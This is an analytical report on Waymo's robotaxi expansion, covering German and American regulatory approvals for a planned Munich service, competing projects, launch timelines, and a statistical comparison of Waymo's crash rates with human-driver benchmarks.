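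Texas is much less demanding, and four of Waymo's 15 cities are there. A 2017 state law allowed driverless cars on public roads if they were insured, registered, able to obey traffic law and fitted with a crash recorder. It also barred cities from adding their own rules. A law passed in 2025 introduced a state authorization for commercial driverless vehicles, but the state grants it largely on the basis of the company's own statements. In Arizona, similarly, a company certifies that its cars meet the state's conditions and gives police and firefighters a plan for dealing with them. It then needs an ordinary ride-hailing permit to charge fares.

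The difference mostly affects timing. In Texas, the launch date depends mainly on when Waymo thinks the cars are ready. In California, it also depends on the schedules of two agencies, and the DMV can later withdraw part of a permission, as it did with freeways in November 2026. Other states fall in between. Particle.news listed separate clearances for testing and commercial service in Nevada, and a ride-hailing permit in Michigan.

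New York is the largest American city where the law prevents a driverless service. The state's traffic law is written for a driver with a hand on the wheel. WABC's *Taxi drivers call on Gov. Hochul to stop Waymo's driverless cars* (2025) reports that the city let Waymo test eight cars in August 2025. It calls the cars driverless, but the permit required a specialist at the wheel, so Waymo could not go beyond the second stage. Boston and Washington, D.C., also had no legal route to a driverless service at the start of 2026.

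### Munich since the announcement

Waymo began preparing for Munich several months before it told the public. It founded a German subsidiary there in May 2026, according to *Waymo To Start Testing in Munich* (Herger, 2026). *Waymo is expanding to Germany, with service in Munich planned for 2027* (Holt, 2026) reports that Waymo also set up companies in several other European countries that summer.

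Waymo announced its plan for Munich on August 25, 2026. Waymo's *Servus München* (2026) sets out the stages the company has followed in American cities. People would start driving the cars manually within weeks and map the streets in detail. Specialists would then sit at the wheel while the software learned local conditions. Waymo aims to open commercial rides to the public "towards the end of 2027".

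Admitting a few hundred invited riders in December 2027 would arguably meet the target as worded, because in American cities Waymo has often spoken of opening to the public when it admitted the first people from a waiting list. Waymo hasn't published a service area, a fleet size or a price for Munich.

On September 16, ntv's *Waymo plant Robotaxi-Start in München und Berlin* (2026) reported that Waymo had teamed up with the Munich insurer Allianz and was probably preparing a launch in Berlin too, though Waymo hasn't announced a service there. German law requires the owner of a driverless car to carry liability insurance that also covers the person supervising it remotely.

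About a week later, someone photographed a Waymo car with a safety driver in one of Munich's road tunnels, as Herger (2026) reported on September 25 in *First Waymo Spotted in Munich*. The cars had therefore arrived on schedule. The photograph can't show whether the person or the software was driving, but it was more likely the person, because Waymo's plan starts with manual driving and the announcement was only a month old.

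### What German law requires

In 2021 Germany passed a law that *Waymo is coming to Munich, with commercial service targeted for late 2027* (The Next Web, 2026) calls the world's first framework for commercial Level 4 vehicles. The law added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz, or StVG). An ordinance, the AFGBV, followed in 2022 and sets out the details of approval and operation. *Bericht aus Deutschland* (Ortgiese, 2025) lists these two texts as the legal basis for autonomous driving in Germany.

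Level 4 driving needs its own law because ordinary traffic law assigns duties to a driver. Germany's 2021 act divides those duties among the manufacturer, the vehicle's owner and a remote supervisor, and requires a driverless service to get several approvals from different authorities.

| Step | Who decides | Waymo in Munich, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping with a person driving | No special approval | Under way |
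| Testing the software with a trained person present | KBA | No permit announced |
| Operating permit for the vehicle | KBA | No permit announced |
| Approval of the operating area | The authority responsible under Bavarian law | No approval announced |
| Passenger transport licence | City of Munich | No licence announced |

Bayerische Staatszeitung's *Robotaxis in München* (2026) reports that Waymo is working with state and city authorities and with the Federal Motor Transport Authority (Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, or KBA), which approves vehicles for the German market. According to IAA Mobility, Waymo plans to go through the approval procedures in parallel with its tests. That saves time, but a requirement that emerges late could force engineers to repeat a stage they thought they had finished.

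#### The vehicle permit

The manufacturer applies to the KBA for an operating permit and must show that the car can drive itself within its operating area without anyone stepping in. Section 1e of the act requires the car to be able to obey traffic law, avoid accidents and, if harm is unavoidable, put human life ahead of property without weighing one person against another by age or other personal traits.

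The car must also stop by itself in the safest place it can find, with its hazard lights on, if its radio connection fails or somebody gains unauthorized access to it. The act calls this a minimal-risk condition. Waymo's cars already pull over when they lose their connection, so the requirement should be familiar. The paperwork will probably be harder, since the applicant has to document the safety of the whole system, including its protection against hacking, for an authority with little experience of such services.

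In Texas and Arizona, the state mostly accepts a company's statement that its car meets the conditions. In Germany, the KBA examines the evidence before it issues a permit, and it can ask outside experts to help.

#### The operating area

A vehicle permit alone doesn't allow the car to drive anywhere. The owner also has to apply for approval of a defined operating area. Newswav's *Uber to launch robotaxis in Munich with Israeli AI company* gives central Munich or particular stretches of motorway as examples. The state authority checks whether the car suits the roads in that area. The operating area resembles Waymo's service area, except that a public authority has to accept the boundary.

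Each enlargement of the service area could therefore require another application. Bavaria would have to approve these unusually quickly for Waymo to expand as fast as it does in the United States, so a large first area would be worth a longer wait.

#### The technical supervisor

German law requires every driverless car to have a human supervisor, who need not be in the car. Section 1d defines this technical supervisor (Technische Aufsicht) as a person who can switch off the driving system during operation and approve maneuvers the car proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the road continuously, and the act sets no maximum number of cars per supervisor.

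If a delivery truck blocks a Munich street and the only way past it crosses a solid white line, the car stops, because it may not decide on its own to break traffic law. It proposes a path and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor can approve the maneuver, but the car does the steering and braking itself and must still reject the maneuver if it would endanger somebody.

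The German supervisor's role is very close to Waymo's remote assistance, but it carries more responsibility. The supervisor has legal duties, including switching the system off when the car signals that this is necessary and contacting the passengers once the car has stopped. A mistake like the one in the American school bus case would raise the question of whether the supervisor had met those duties.

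Staff qualifications could be an obstacle. The ordinance originally required supervisors to have an engineering degree or a comparable technical qualification, as well as a driving licence. Waymo would need few of them. At its ratio of one remote worker for every 43 cars, a fleet of 100 would need two or three people on duty at a time, or about a dozen to cover nights and weekends. But Waymo may not be able to send requests from cars in Germany to its existing staff in Arizona or the Philippines unless those workers meet the German standard.

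The act also requires the owner of a driverless car to store data whenever the technical supervisor intervenes, and after accidents, near misses and unplanned evasive maneuvers. The data doesn't automatically become public, but the KBA can demand it and could then learn how often the cars get help, which Waymo has refused to publish in the United States.

#### The passenger transport licence

Carrying people for money requires a licence under a separate law, the Passenger Transport Act (Personenbeförderungsgesetz). In Munich, the city issues these licences. None of the ordinary licence categories fits a robotaxi well.

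- A taxi may pick up passengers on the street, but the city sets its fares and it has to accept trips that an operator might prefer to refuse.
- A hire car, the category that Uber's partners use in Germany, can set its own prices. After a trip it must return to its base unless a new booking has come in.
- A pooled service carries several passengers with different bookings at once, which Waymo doesn't offer.

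The return rule for hire cars would raise Waymo's costs by adding to the service's already large share of empty miles. Taxi status would mean giving up control over prices. The act also lets authorities license new kinds of service on trial for up to five years, which looks like the most natural route for a first robotaxi fleet. Waymo hasn't said which route it will take.

### European vehicle approval and its cap

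Approval by the KBA under the German act is valid only in Germany. The European Union has a second route through Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets technical rules for fully automated vehicles. A car approved under that regulation in one member state can get approval in all of them, but each country still decides where and how a driverless service may run.

The regulation as adopted in 2022 covers only small series, which for passenger cars means at most 1,500 vehicles of a type per year across the EU. The European Commission announced plans in 2025 to relax the limits on automated vehicles.

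Even the original cap would hardly limit Waymo in Munich. Its largest American fleet, in the San Francisco Bay Area, has a little over 1,200 cars and took years to reach that size. The cap would matter if Waymo supplied Munich, Madrid and Berlin at once, because the three cities would share one yearly allowance. The German permit seems more direct for a single city, but the European one becomes more attractive with each country Waymo adds.

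### Which car Munich will get

Waymo hasn't named the vehicle for its public service. Kirstaedter cites a Business Insider report that Waymo will begin with a small fleet of I-Paces, and Waymo's German web page shows one. newmobility.news' *Waymo picks BMW’s backyard for first EU robotaxi service* (2026) calls the I-Pace an obvious choice for mapping and early tests but suggests the Ojai could take over once the service grows.

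The I-Pace would be the easy car to start with in Munich, because Jaguar sold it in Europe and European authorities know the basic vehicle well. Continuing with it would be awkward. Waymo can't get any more I-Paces, so each one it ships to Munich is one fewer in America, and the car's older sensors are less suited to snow.

The Ojai's Chinese origin would cost Waymo much less in Europe than it does in America. The EU charges an ordinary duty of 10 percent on imported cars, and in 2024 it added 18.8 percent on electric cars from Geely's group. On the van's declared value of $38,000, the two duties total about $11,000, less than a quarter of the $48,450 Waymo owes on each van in the United States. newmobility.news cautions that the exact duty would depend on how customs officials classify the vehicle.

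Hyundai's Ioniq 5 would avoid the additional duty on Chinese cars. Waymo began autonomous tests of it in July 2026, according to newmobility.news, so it is the least mature of the three. Waymo would need a separate KBA permit for each model it uses. If it started with the I-Pace and switched a year later, it would have to repeat much of the vehicle approval, so it has good reason to apply with the Ojai or the Ioniq 5 from the beginning, even if it uses I-Paces for mapping.

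Winter affects both the choice of car and the launch date. Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, has called snow and ice among the toughest conditions for self-driving cars, and Kirstaedter writes that Waymo keeps safety drivers aboard in American cities with harsh winters. If the service launches towards the end of 2027, it will take its first paying passengers just as the snow arrives. Waymo has one full winter in Munich before then, 2026–27, and may spend much of it mapping. Denver's winter should give an early idea of whether the cars can run on bad days in a Bavarian January.

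### How Munich and Germany have responded

Politicians welcomed the plan. Bavaria's economy minister, Hubert Aiwanger, called it a "milestone", according to Kirstaedter. In Waymo's announcement, Florian Herrmann, who heads the Bavarian State Chancellery, promised to cut red tape and move quickly from tests to a working service. Christian Hirte, a parliamentary state secretary in the federal transport ministry, cited Waymo's choice as proof that the 2021 law offers legal certainty, but added that Europe should develop such technology itself.

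Hirte's support may matter more than such statements usually do, because the KBA belongs to that ministry. But it doesn't decide a technical approval, and the ministry would share the blame if it rushed a car onto the road and the car injured someone.

The City of Munich's brief, friendly response, *The robotaxi provider Waymo is coming to Munich*, mostly repeats the company's timetable and, for approval, points to Waymo's talks with the authorities. It predicts that Munich will be only the second European city with commercial robotaxis, after London. The Next Web reports that a company called Verne already runs a commercial service in Zagreb, so Munich can be third at best.

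Germans in general seem open to robotaxis. Bitkom (2026), the association of Germany's digital companies, reported on the day of the announcement that 56 percent would get into a self-driving taxi. Bitkom's members have an interest in that result, and being willing to try a robotaxi once doesn't mean being willing to give up the U-Bahn. Waymo describes its service as a complement to public transport, cycling and walking. It also quotes the head of a guide dog school, who says that blind passengers with dogs face barriers when using ordinary taxis.

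Taxi and hire-car drivers have more to lose. In March 2026, a London drivers' union declared a "state of emergency" over Waymo's plans, TaxiPoint reported in *Private hire representatives declare "STATE OF EMERGENCY"*. In Munich, such a conflict is most likely to arise over the transport licence, because it is the only approval that concerns competition with taxis rather than the safety of the car.

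BMW, which is based in Munich, is staying out of robotaxis. Abendzeitung's *Robotaxis in München* (2026) reports that the company wants to focus on private cars, but that the car industry analyst Ferdinand Dudenhöffer suspects less flattering reasons.

### Rival plans in Germany

Uber has also picked Munich, where it has two projects. One is with Momenta, a Chinese developer, and was due to begin tests in 2026 with human safety operators, according to Digital Watch's *Momenta set for first European robotaxi rollout with Uber in Germany*. Momenta has an advantage over Waymo in Germany because Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Audi already sell cars with its driver-assistance software, although this gives it experience with Level 2 systems rather than driverless ones. More than 400,000 vehicles carry the software, according to EVMagz.

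Uber and its other partner, the Israeli company Autobrains, announced their project in June 2026, with Munich as the first city, "subject to regulatory approval" (Euronews, 2026). The system runs on Nvidia's computers and is intended to work with ordinary cars from various brands. Lyft has also announced plans to bring Baidu's robotaxis to Germany and Britain from 2026.

The most advanced German project is in Hamburg, where Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA runs self-driving versions of the ID. Buzz, an electric van. Bitkom says MOIA was the first company in Germany to test an autonomous ride service with passengers, starting in mid-July 2026. Safety drivers were still aboard in August. MOIA plans a different business from Waymo's. Sascha Meyer, one of its managing directors, told Hetzner (2025), in *Why Volkswagen is convinced Waymo and Tesla are vulnerable*, that Volkswagen wants to help existing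 transport providers, not drive them out of business.

Volkswagen knows the German authorities as well as any company does, but five years after the act passed, MOIA still had people at the wheel. The Next Web notes that no German company has used the act to run a driverless commercial fleet at scale. This may be because the technology wasn't ready, which is less of a problem for Waymo. But it also means nobody has yet taken a large robotaxi service through all the approvals, so Waymo can't copy a successful application or use past cases to predict how long one takes.

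### London, Tokyo and whether the date will hold

Waymo's two older foreign projects are the best test of its timetable because both are in right-hand-drive countries with unfamiliar regulators, and Waymo had planned to open both in 2026.

| City | Announced | Target for public rides | State in late summer or autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | December 2024 | 2026 | Testing, not open |
| London | October 2025 | 2026 | Testing, not open |
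| Munich | August 2026 | Late 2027 | Cars on the streets with people at the wheel |
| Toronto | Autumn 2026 | 2028 | Preparing |

In October 2025 Waymo said that it would first test its cars in London with safety drivers and begin fully autonomous operations there in 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Alphabet’s Waymo to Launch Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service in London in 2026* (2025). Its I-Paces were on the streets before the end of 2025, when LBC's *Waymo's self-driving robotaxis arrive in London ahead of 2026 UK launch* reported one at the Abbey Road crossing. By March 2026, TaxiPoint expected a passenger pilot and then a wider rollout later in the year.

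Business Travel News Europe's *Waymo chooses Munich as first EU robotaxi destination* reported that at the end of August Waymo still planned to launch in London by the end of 2026. It had applied for a British licence, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Is Expanding to Germany* (2026). Britain passed a law on automated vehicles in 2024 but planned to bring it fully into force only in 2027, so a launch before then depends on a government pilot scheme. By the end of October, Waymo had no public service in London.

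Tokyo has taken longer. Drivers from a local taxi company, Nihon Kotsu, began mapping the city in Waymo's cars in April 2025. In August 2026, Just Auto still described the work as testing, and the service hadn't opened by the end of October, a year and a half after mapping began.

Waymo seems to have become more cautious. Its target for Toronto, which it announced after Munich, is 2028. It is also preparing for a service in the Madrid region, which would be its second in the EU.

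If Munich takes 13 months to go from first tests to first public riders, as Nashville did, tests starting in September 2026 would lead to a launch in October 2027, about two months before Waymo's target. Winter could use up that margin, as could delays at the KBA, the Bavarian authorities or the city, none of which has approved a service like this before. If Munich takes as long as Tokyo has so far, the first riders will get in around March 2028. A slip into 2028 is more likely than not. The technology is probably a smaller risk than the approvals, since Waymo has already launched in 15 cities. The earliest useful sign of progress would be a KBA operating permit for a named vehicle. If Waymo doesn't have one by the summer of 2027, it will almost certainly miss its target.

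## Crash rates compared with human drivers

In September 2026 Waymo reported 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles. That percentage covers crashes in which anyone was hurt, however slightly, inside or outside the Waymo car and regardless of fault. It excludes collisions without injuries and gives little information about deaths.

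### How the comparison works

Waymo's crash counts come from reports it must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order, a federal reporting rule for automated vehicles. The counts for human drivers come from police records. Most of the method deals with the differences between these two sources, as the 82 percent figure illustrates.

Waymo's published rates imply 183 injury-causing crashes through June 2026. Dividing by 271.3 million driverless miles gives 0.67 per million miles.

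Waymo estimates the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads, called the human benchmark, from police-reported injury crashes in the counties where it operates. It counts only crashes involving passenger vehicles on surface streets and divides by the miles such vehicles drove there. Because crashes are more common in dense neighborhoods, Waymo weights each part of a county by how much its own cars drive there. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo also divides the human rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half.

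The result is 3.77 per million miles, or about 1,024 crashes over Waymo's distance:

reduction = 1 − (0.67 ÷ 3.77) = 82 percent

The difference between 1,024 and 183 is the 841 "fewer" crashes that Waymo reports.

Some of that difference could be luck. The same cars on the same streets might have 165 injury crashes over another 271.3 million miles, or 200. The Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 157 to 212 crashes, which corresponds to a reduction of 79 to 85 percent. The human crash rate adds almost no uncertainty of this kind because it is based on billions of miles of driving.

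The interval doesn't account for error in the benchmark, which is the bigger worry. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74 percent. For Waymo to be no safer than human drivers, the benchmark would have to be 5.6 times the true human crash rate.

Crash rates for Waymo and human drivers also have to use the same unit. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so it should be compared with the 3.3 figure. Using the 1.9 figure overstates a self-driving fleet's risk relative to human drivers by nearly a factor of two.

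### Results through June 2026

The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published rates, percentages and crash totals. The intervals come from applying the Poisson calculation to those counts, with the benchmark treated as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
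| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 13 | 286 | 95% | 92–98% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 64–92% |

The figures for three of these outcomes round to 82 percent, so a headline with that number could refer to any of them. Waymo's announcement used the number for injury-causing crashes.

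The result for serious injuries is the most striking, but it is based on only three crashes. Waymo's figures through December 2025 also imply three. Its cars then drove another 100 million miles with no more recorded, although the benchmark predicts about 20 over that distance. Delays in getting police reports may partly explain this, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it and lists the crash as "unknown" until it obtains the report.

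The other rates have stayed fairly steady as the fleet has grown. In the first half of 2026, Waymo had about 0.61 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.71 up to the end of 2025. Crashes with an airbag deployment rose from 0.28 to 0.32 per million miles. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

The reduction in injury crashes varies widely by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72. Its cars can avoid running red lights, but they have less control over whether another driver hits them from behind. Waymo had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, and these make up nearly half of its total.

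Waymo's announcement also said that "at least 841 people" avoided injury, assuming that each of the 841 avoided crashes would have hurt at least one person. The estimate also assumes that human drivers would have driven every one of Waymo's miles, including the empty ones. Someone who takes their own car across town drives no empty miles. If 48 percent of Waymo's miles are empty, as in California in the third quarter, it drives 1.9 total miles for each mile with a passenger. Per mile with a passenger, the reduction falls from 82 percent to about 66 percent. The 82 percent figure is fairer if the ride replaces an Uber, which also drives many empty miles.

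### The studies behind the method

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of this method on 7.1 million driverless miles. They found 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks. At today's benchmark rate, human drivers would have only one or two serious-injury crashes over that distance, so the study had too little data to show much about severe harm.

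Kusano's team repeated the comparison over 56.7 million miles, through January 2025, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). They sorted crashes into 11 types and matched the human data to the same vehicle types, road types and locations. Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96 percent lower than the human rate (interval 87 to 99 percent), and its rate of airbag crashes of that type was 91 percent lower (interval 76 to 98 percent). Boing Boing (2025) reported that Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes of all types was 85 percent lower. No crash type was significantly more common for Waymo, although some types had so few crashes that only a large increase would have been detectable.

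Waymo employees wrote both papers, which appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo says outsiders can reproduce its results because it publishes the mileage and the identification number of every crash report it uses. This addresses doubts about the arithmetic, but outsiders still depend on Waymo for the mileage, which no federal rule requires it to disclose.

Unlike the crash rates, insurance claims partly account for fault, because a liability insurer generally pays only if its customer was responsible. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, first studied 3.8 million miles and found 76 percent fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers and no injury claims.

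A second study covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's rate of property-damage claims was 88 percent lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of injury claims was 92 percent lower, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Swiss Re also compared Waymo with human drivers in recent cars that have modern driver-assistance features and found reductions of 86 and 90 percent, so the advantage doesn't come mainly from comparing new cars with old ones.

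### Analyses by outsiders

The main independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. It compared federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 with state records of police-reported crashes.

Waymo raised the human crash count to account for unreported crashes. The researchers instead removed crashes from the self-driving companies' reports if a reasonable person wouldn't have reported them to the police. For example, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an airbag deployment made a crash reportable, but a crash in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene didn't qualify. Only 22 percent of the 736 crashes met this standard, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo.

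Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Because Waymo had only 64 crashes, chance alone gives the 68 percent reduction an uncertainty interval of roughly 60 to 76 percent.

IIHS found an 81 percent reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82 percent. This agreement is the best evidence that Waymo's correction for unreported crashes didn't create its result, because IIHS corrected the other side of the comparison. But IIHS had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would report, and its study ends before most of Waymo's expansion. Waymo has since driven more than four times as many miles as the study covered.

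IIHS also criticized the federal data. Its researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports, and they couldn't calculate crash rates for other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, avoided the mileage problem by comparing the types of crashes that self-driving cars and human drivers have. The study used a language model to sort 828 federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which a vehicle turns across another's path, as in an unprotected left turn, was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions used. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56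 times as large, also depending on the definitions.

In the more serious rear-end crashes, self-driving cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Jang's data include Cruise and other companies, but Waymo accounts for about four-fifths of the driverless crashes. The study can't show that any crash type became rarer per mile, but its results are consistent with those of studies that measure crashes per mile.

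Journalists have also tried to determine who was at fault. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* reviewed 45 crashes from mid-February to mid-August 2025 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. The Waymo wasn't moving in 24 of them, and another vehicle hit it from behind in 7 more. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* later looked at 78 such crashes from a period when Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles.

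These reviews are useful, but they rely on descriptions that Waymo wrote. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle. The language model, which read only the companies' descriptions, recognized this in 7 of them. Human readers may do better, but they have the same one-sided descriptions.

### Average drivers and empty cars

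The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog SF (2026) reported that Waymo beat the human safety standard in the IIHS results, but called that standard "way too low". A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver would want to know how the two compare.

Waymo replies that it measures its effect on the roads as they are, including drunk drivers. It also says that a sober benchmark would need separate figures for the miles people drive sober and drunk, which nobody collects. In simulations, it does compare its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who keeps their eyes on the danger. Waymo's answer is reasonable for a city deciding whether to allow the service, but it doesn't help passengers much.

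Professional drivers would be a natural alternative to average drivers as a benchmark. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared self-driving cars with human Uber drivers in San Francisco, but by then Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles from its pilot service to the California Public Utilities Commission. Repeating the study with today's mileage would be more informative than another comparison with average drivers, though Waymo says suitable public data on taxi and ride-hailing crashes don't exist.

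Another objection is that an empty car has no passengers to injure. Jang found that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger. Among the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 14 percent of those with an empty self-driving car, 44 percent of those with an occupied one, and 66 percent of those with a human driver. Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the apparent gap in severity.

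Whether a Waymo carries a passenger affects how often its crashes injure someone, but not how often it crashes. If every Waymo had carried a passenger and injuries had risen in line with Jang's figures, the 183 injury crashes would become about 285, and the reduction would be 72 percent instead of 82 percent. This is a rough estimate because Jang used a small sample and a different definition of a crash.

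Waymo replies, convincingly, that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes with an airbag deployment are also down 82 percent. The airbag comparison also involves no adjustment for unreported crashes, so it is probably the most trustworthy line in the table, though Waymo puts the injury figure in its announcements.

### Old cities and new ones

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
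|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 52 | 180 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 55 | 553 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 58 | 167 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 11 | 68 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 7 | 56 | 87% |

Waymo's rate is similar everywhere, between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles. The human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so most of the variation in the last column comes from the benchmark.

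San Francisco has a large effect on the total because it accounts for 30 percent of the miles but more than half of the expected crashes. Without it, the overall reduction would be 73 percent. IIHS found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes in San Francisco was only 35 percent below that of human drivers, compared with 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles. The two results for San Francisco can both be right, because IIHS included crashes without injuries and covered an earlier period. But a large error in the benchmark would affect the total most if it were in San Francisco.

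A city's early crash figures can be unreliable, as in Austin. IIHS put Waymo's crash rate there 4 percent above that of human drivers, but Teoh said the sample was too small for a firm conclusion, according to Webull. Over 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo's injury rate is 84 percent below the benchmark.

The comparison leaves out 10 of Waymo's 15 cities because Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles in them. Atlanta is the best available test of whether Waymo's safety record holds in a new city, since service there began only in 2025. Based on seven injury crashes in Atlanta, Waymo's injury crash rate there is estimated to be about 74 to 95 percent lower than that of human drivers. This is encouraging for other warm American cities.

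Waymo acknowledges that none of the cities in its comparison gets appreciable snow, so neither its own record nor the human benchmark includes driving in it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how safely the cars would drive in a Munich winter. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars have driven only on urban roads that Waymo had already mapped.

Waymo also limits the comparison to surface streets and says it has too few freeway miles for a separate one. The human benchmark leaves out freeways too, so the exclusion is fair to both sides, but the 82 percent figure doesn't measure how the cars handle traffic at 65 mph.

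### Every collision in California

In separate data for California, Waymo reported 201 collisions to the CPUC for the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, even though its cars drove 18 percent more miles. Hubbard calculates a third-quarter rate of 6.0 collisions per million miles, the lowest in the seven quarters the agency has published in this format. The second-quarter rate works out to about 10.3.

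The CPUC figure of 6.0 is much higher than 0.67, and higher than the 4.06 that IIHS found for human drivers, but the CPUC counts any contact, however minor, while IIHS counts only crashes that the police recorded. Drivers who tap a bumper while parking usually don't report it. In 41 percent of the crashes that Waymo reports to the federal government, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. No human benchmark exists for contacts this minor, so the CPUC series can't show whether Waymo is better or worse than human drivers.

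It can show whether Waymo is improving. More empty miles could have lowered the rate if the extra driving was on quiet streets, but Hubbard finds that collisions per ride also fell, by about 29 percent. The drop is too large to be chance, but its cause is unclear, and one quarter of improvement is not enough to establish a trend.

### Deaths

Deaths are so rare that Waymo's 271.3 million miles are too few to judge its death rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At that rate, three or four deaths would be expected over the distance Waymo has driven.

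Reyes Law, a law firm that tracks these cases, lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars through August 2026 and says the records don't establish that a Waymo caused any of the deaths.

- San Francisco, January 2025. Waymo blamed a human driver, NBC Bay Area reported. NHTSA's data don't record fault.
- Tempe, Arizona, September 2025. The firm's conclusion applies here too, and Tempe is in the Phoenix area, where Waymo's data imply one crash with a serious injury or death.
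- Dallas, August 2026. Another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of an empty Waymo, as Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reported from information released by Waymo and the police.

The first two fall within the period and cities of the comparison. Average human drivers would be expected to have three or four deaths over the same distance, but they would have two or fewer about a third of the time. The data are compatible with a death rate anywhere from less than a tenth of the human rate to twice that rate. Even zero deaths would barely have counted as evidence of a lower rate, because average drivers would have about a 3 percent chance of the same result.

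The human rate is also a crude benchmark. It includes rural roads and freeways, where Waymo has hardly driven, and it counts people killed instead of vehicles involved. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate includes one death, even though two vehicles were in a fatal crash. The right benchmark for Waymo could therefore be somewhat higher or lower than 1.1 to 1.4.

If there were no further deaths after the one in Dallas, Waymo would need a little over 700 million miles in total to show a death rate below the national average with 95 percent confidence. At the 6 million miles a week it was driving in late November, it would reach that total around the end of 2027. Until then, the evidence that Waymo prevents deaths is indirect. The strongest evidence is the fall in serious-injury crashes, since that category includes fatal ones. Waymo's researchers also reconstructed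 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results deserve less weight than the road data because a simulation can omit factors its designers didn't think of.

### Harms that crash rates leave out

Hawkins (2026) reported in March, in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, made a similar point about the IIHS study, telling reporters that crash data can miss unsafe behavior that doesn't end in a collision.

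Waymo replies that its data include crashes in which another vehicle hits a Waymo stopped in the road. Its comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo, such as when a driver swerves around a stopped one and hits someone else. The same normally applies to human drivers in police data, but the rule could still favor Waymo if its cars stop in awkward places more often than people do.

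The comparison leaves out incidents that don't involve a crash, such as a Waymo blocking an ambulance or driving past a stopped school bus. Trips with such incidents slightly lower Waymo's crash rate, because they add miles but no crash.

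## Failures on the road, investigations and recalls

Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses, into flood water and into closed freeway lanes, and they have got in the way of ambulances and police. Most of these incidents didn't involve a collision, but they led to five of the six recalls Waymo filed in 2025 and 2026, and to the company losing access to California's freeways in November 2026.

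The sensors often weren't at fault. In several cases the car detected the hazard, but the software then gave something else a higher priority.

### How a software recall works

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its product must report it to NHTSA and provide a remedy. Often the agency has already started asking questions by then, having learned of the problem from complaints, news reports or the company's own crash reports. When a problem looks serious, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation opens a preliminary evaluation and sends the company a list of questions.

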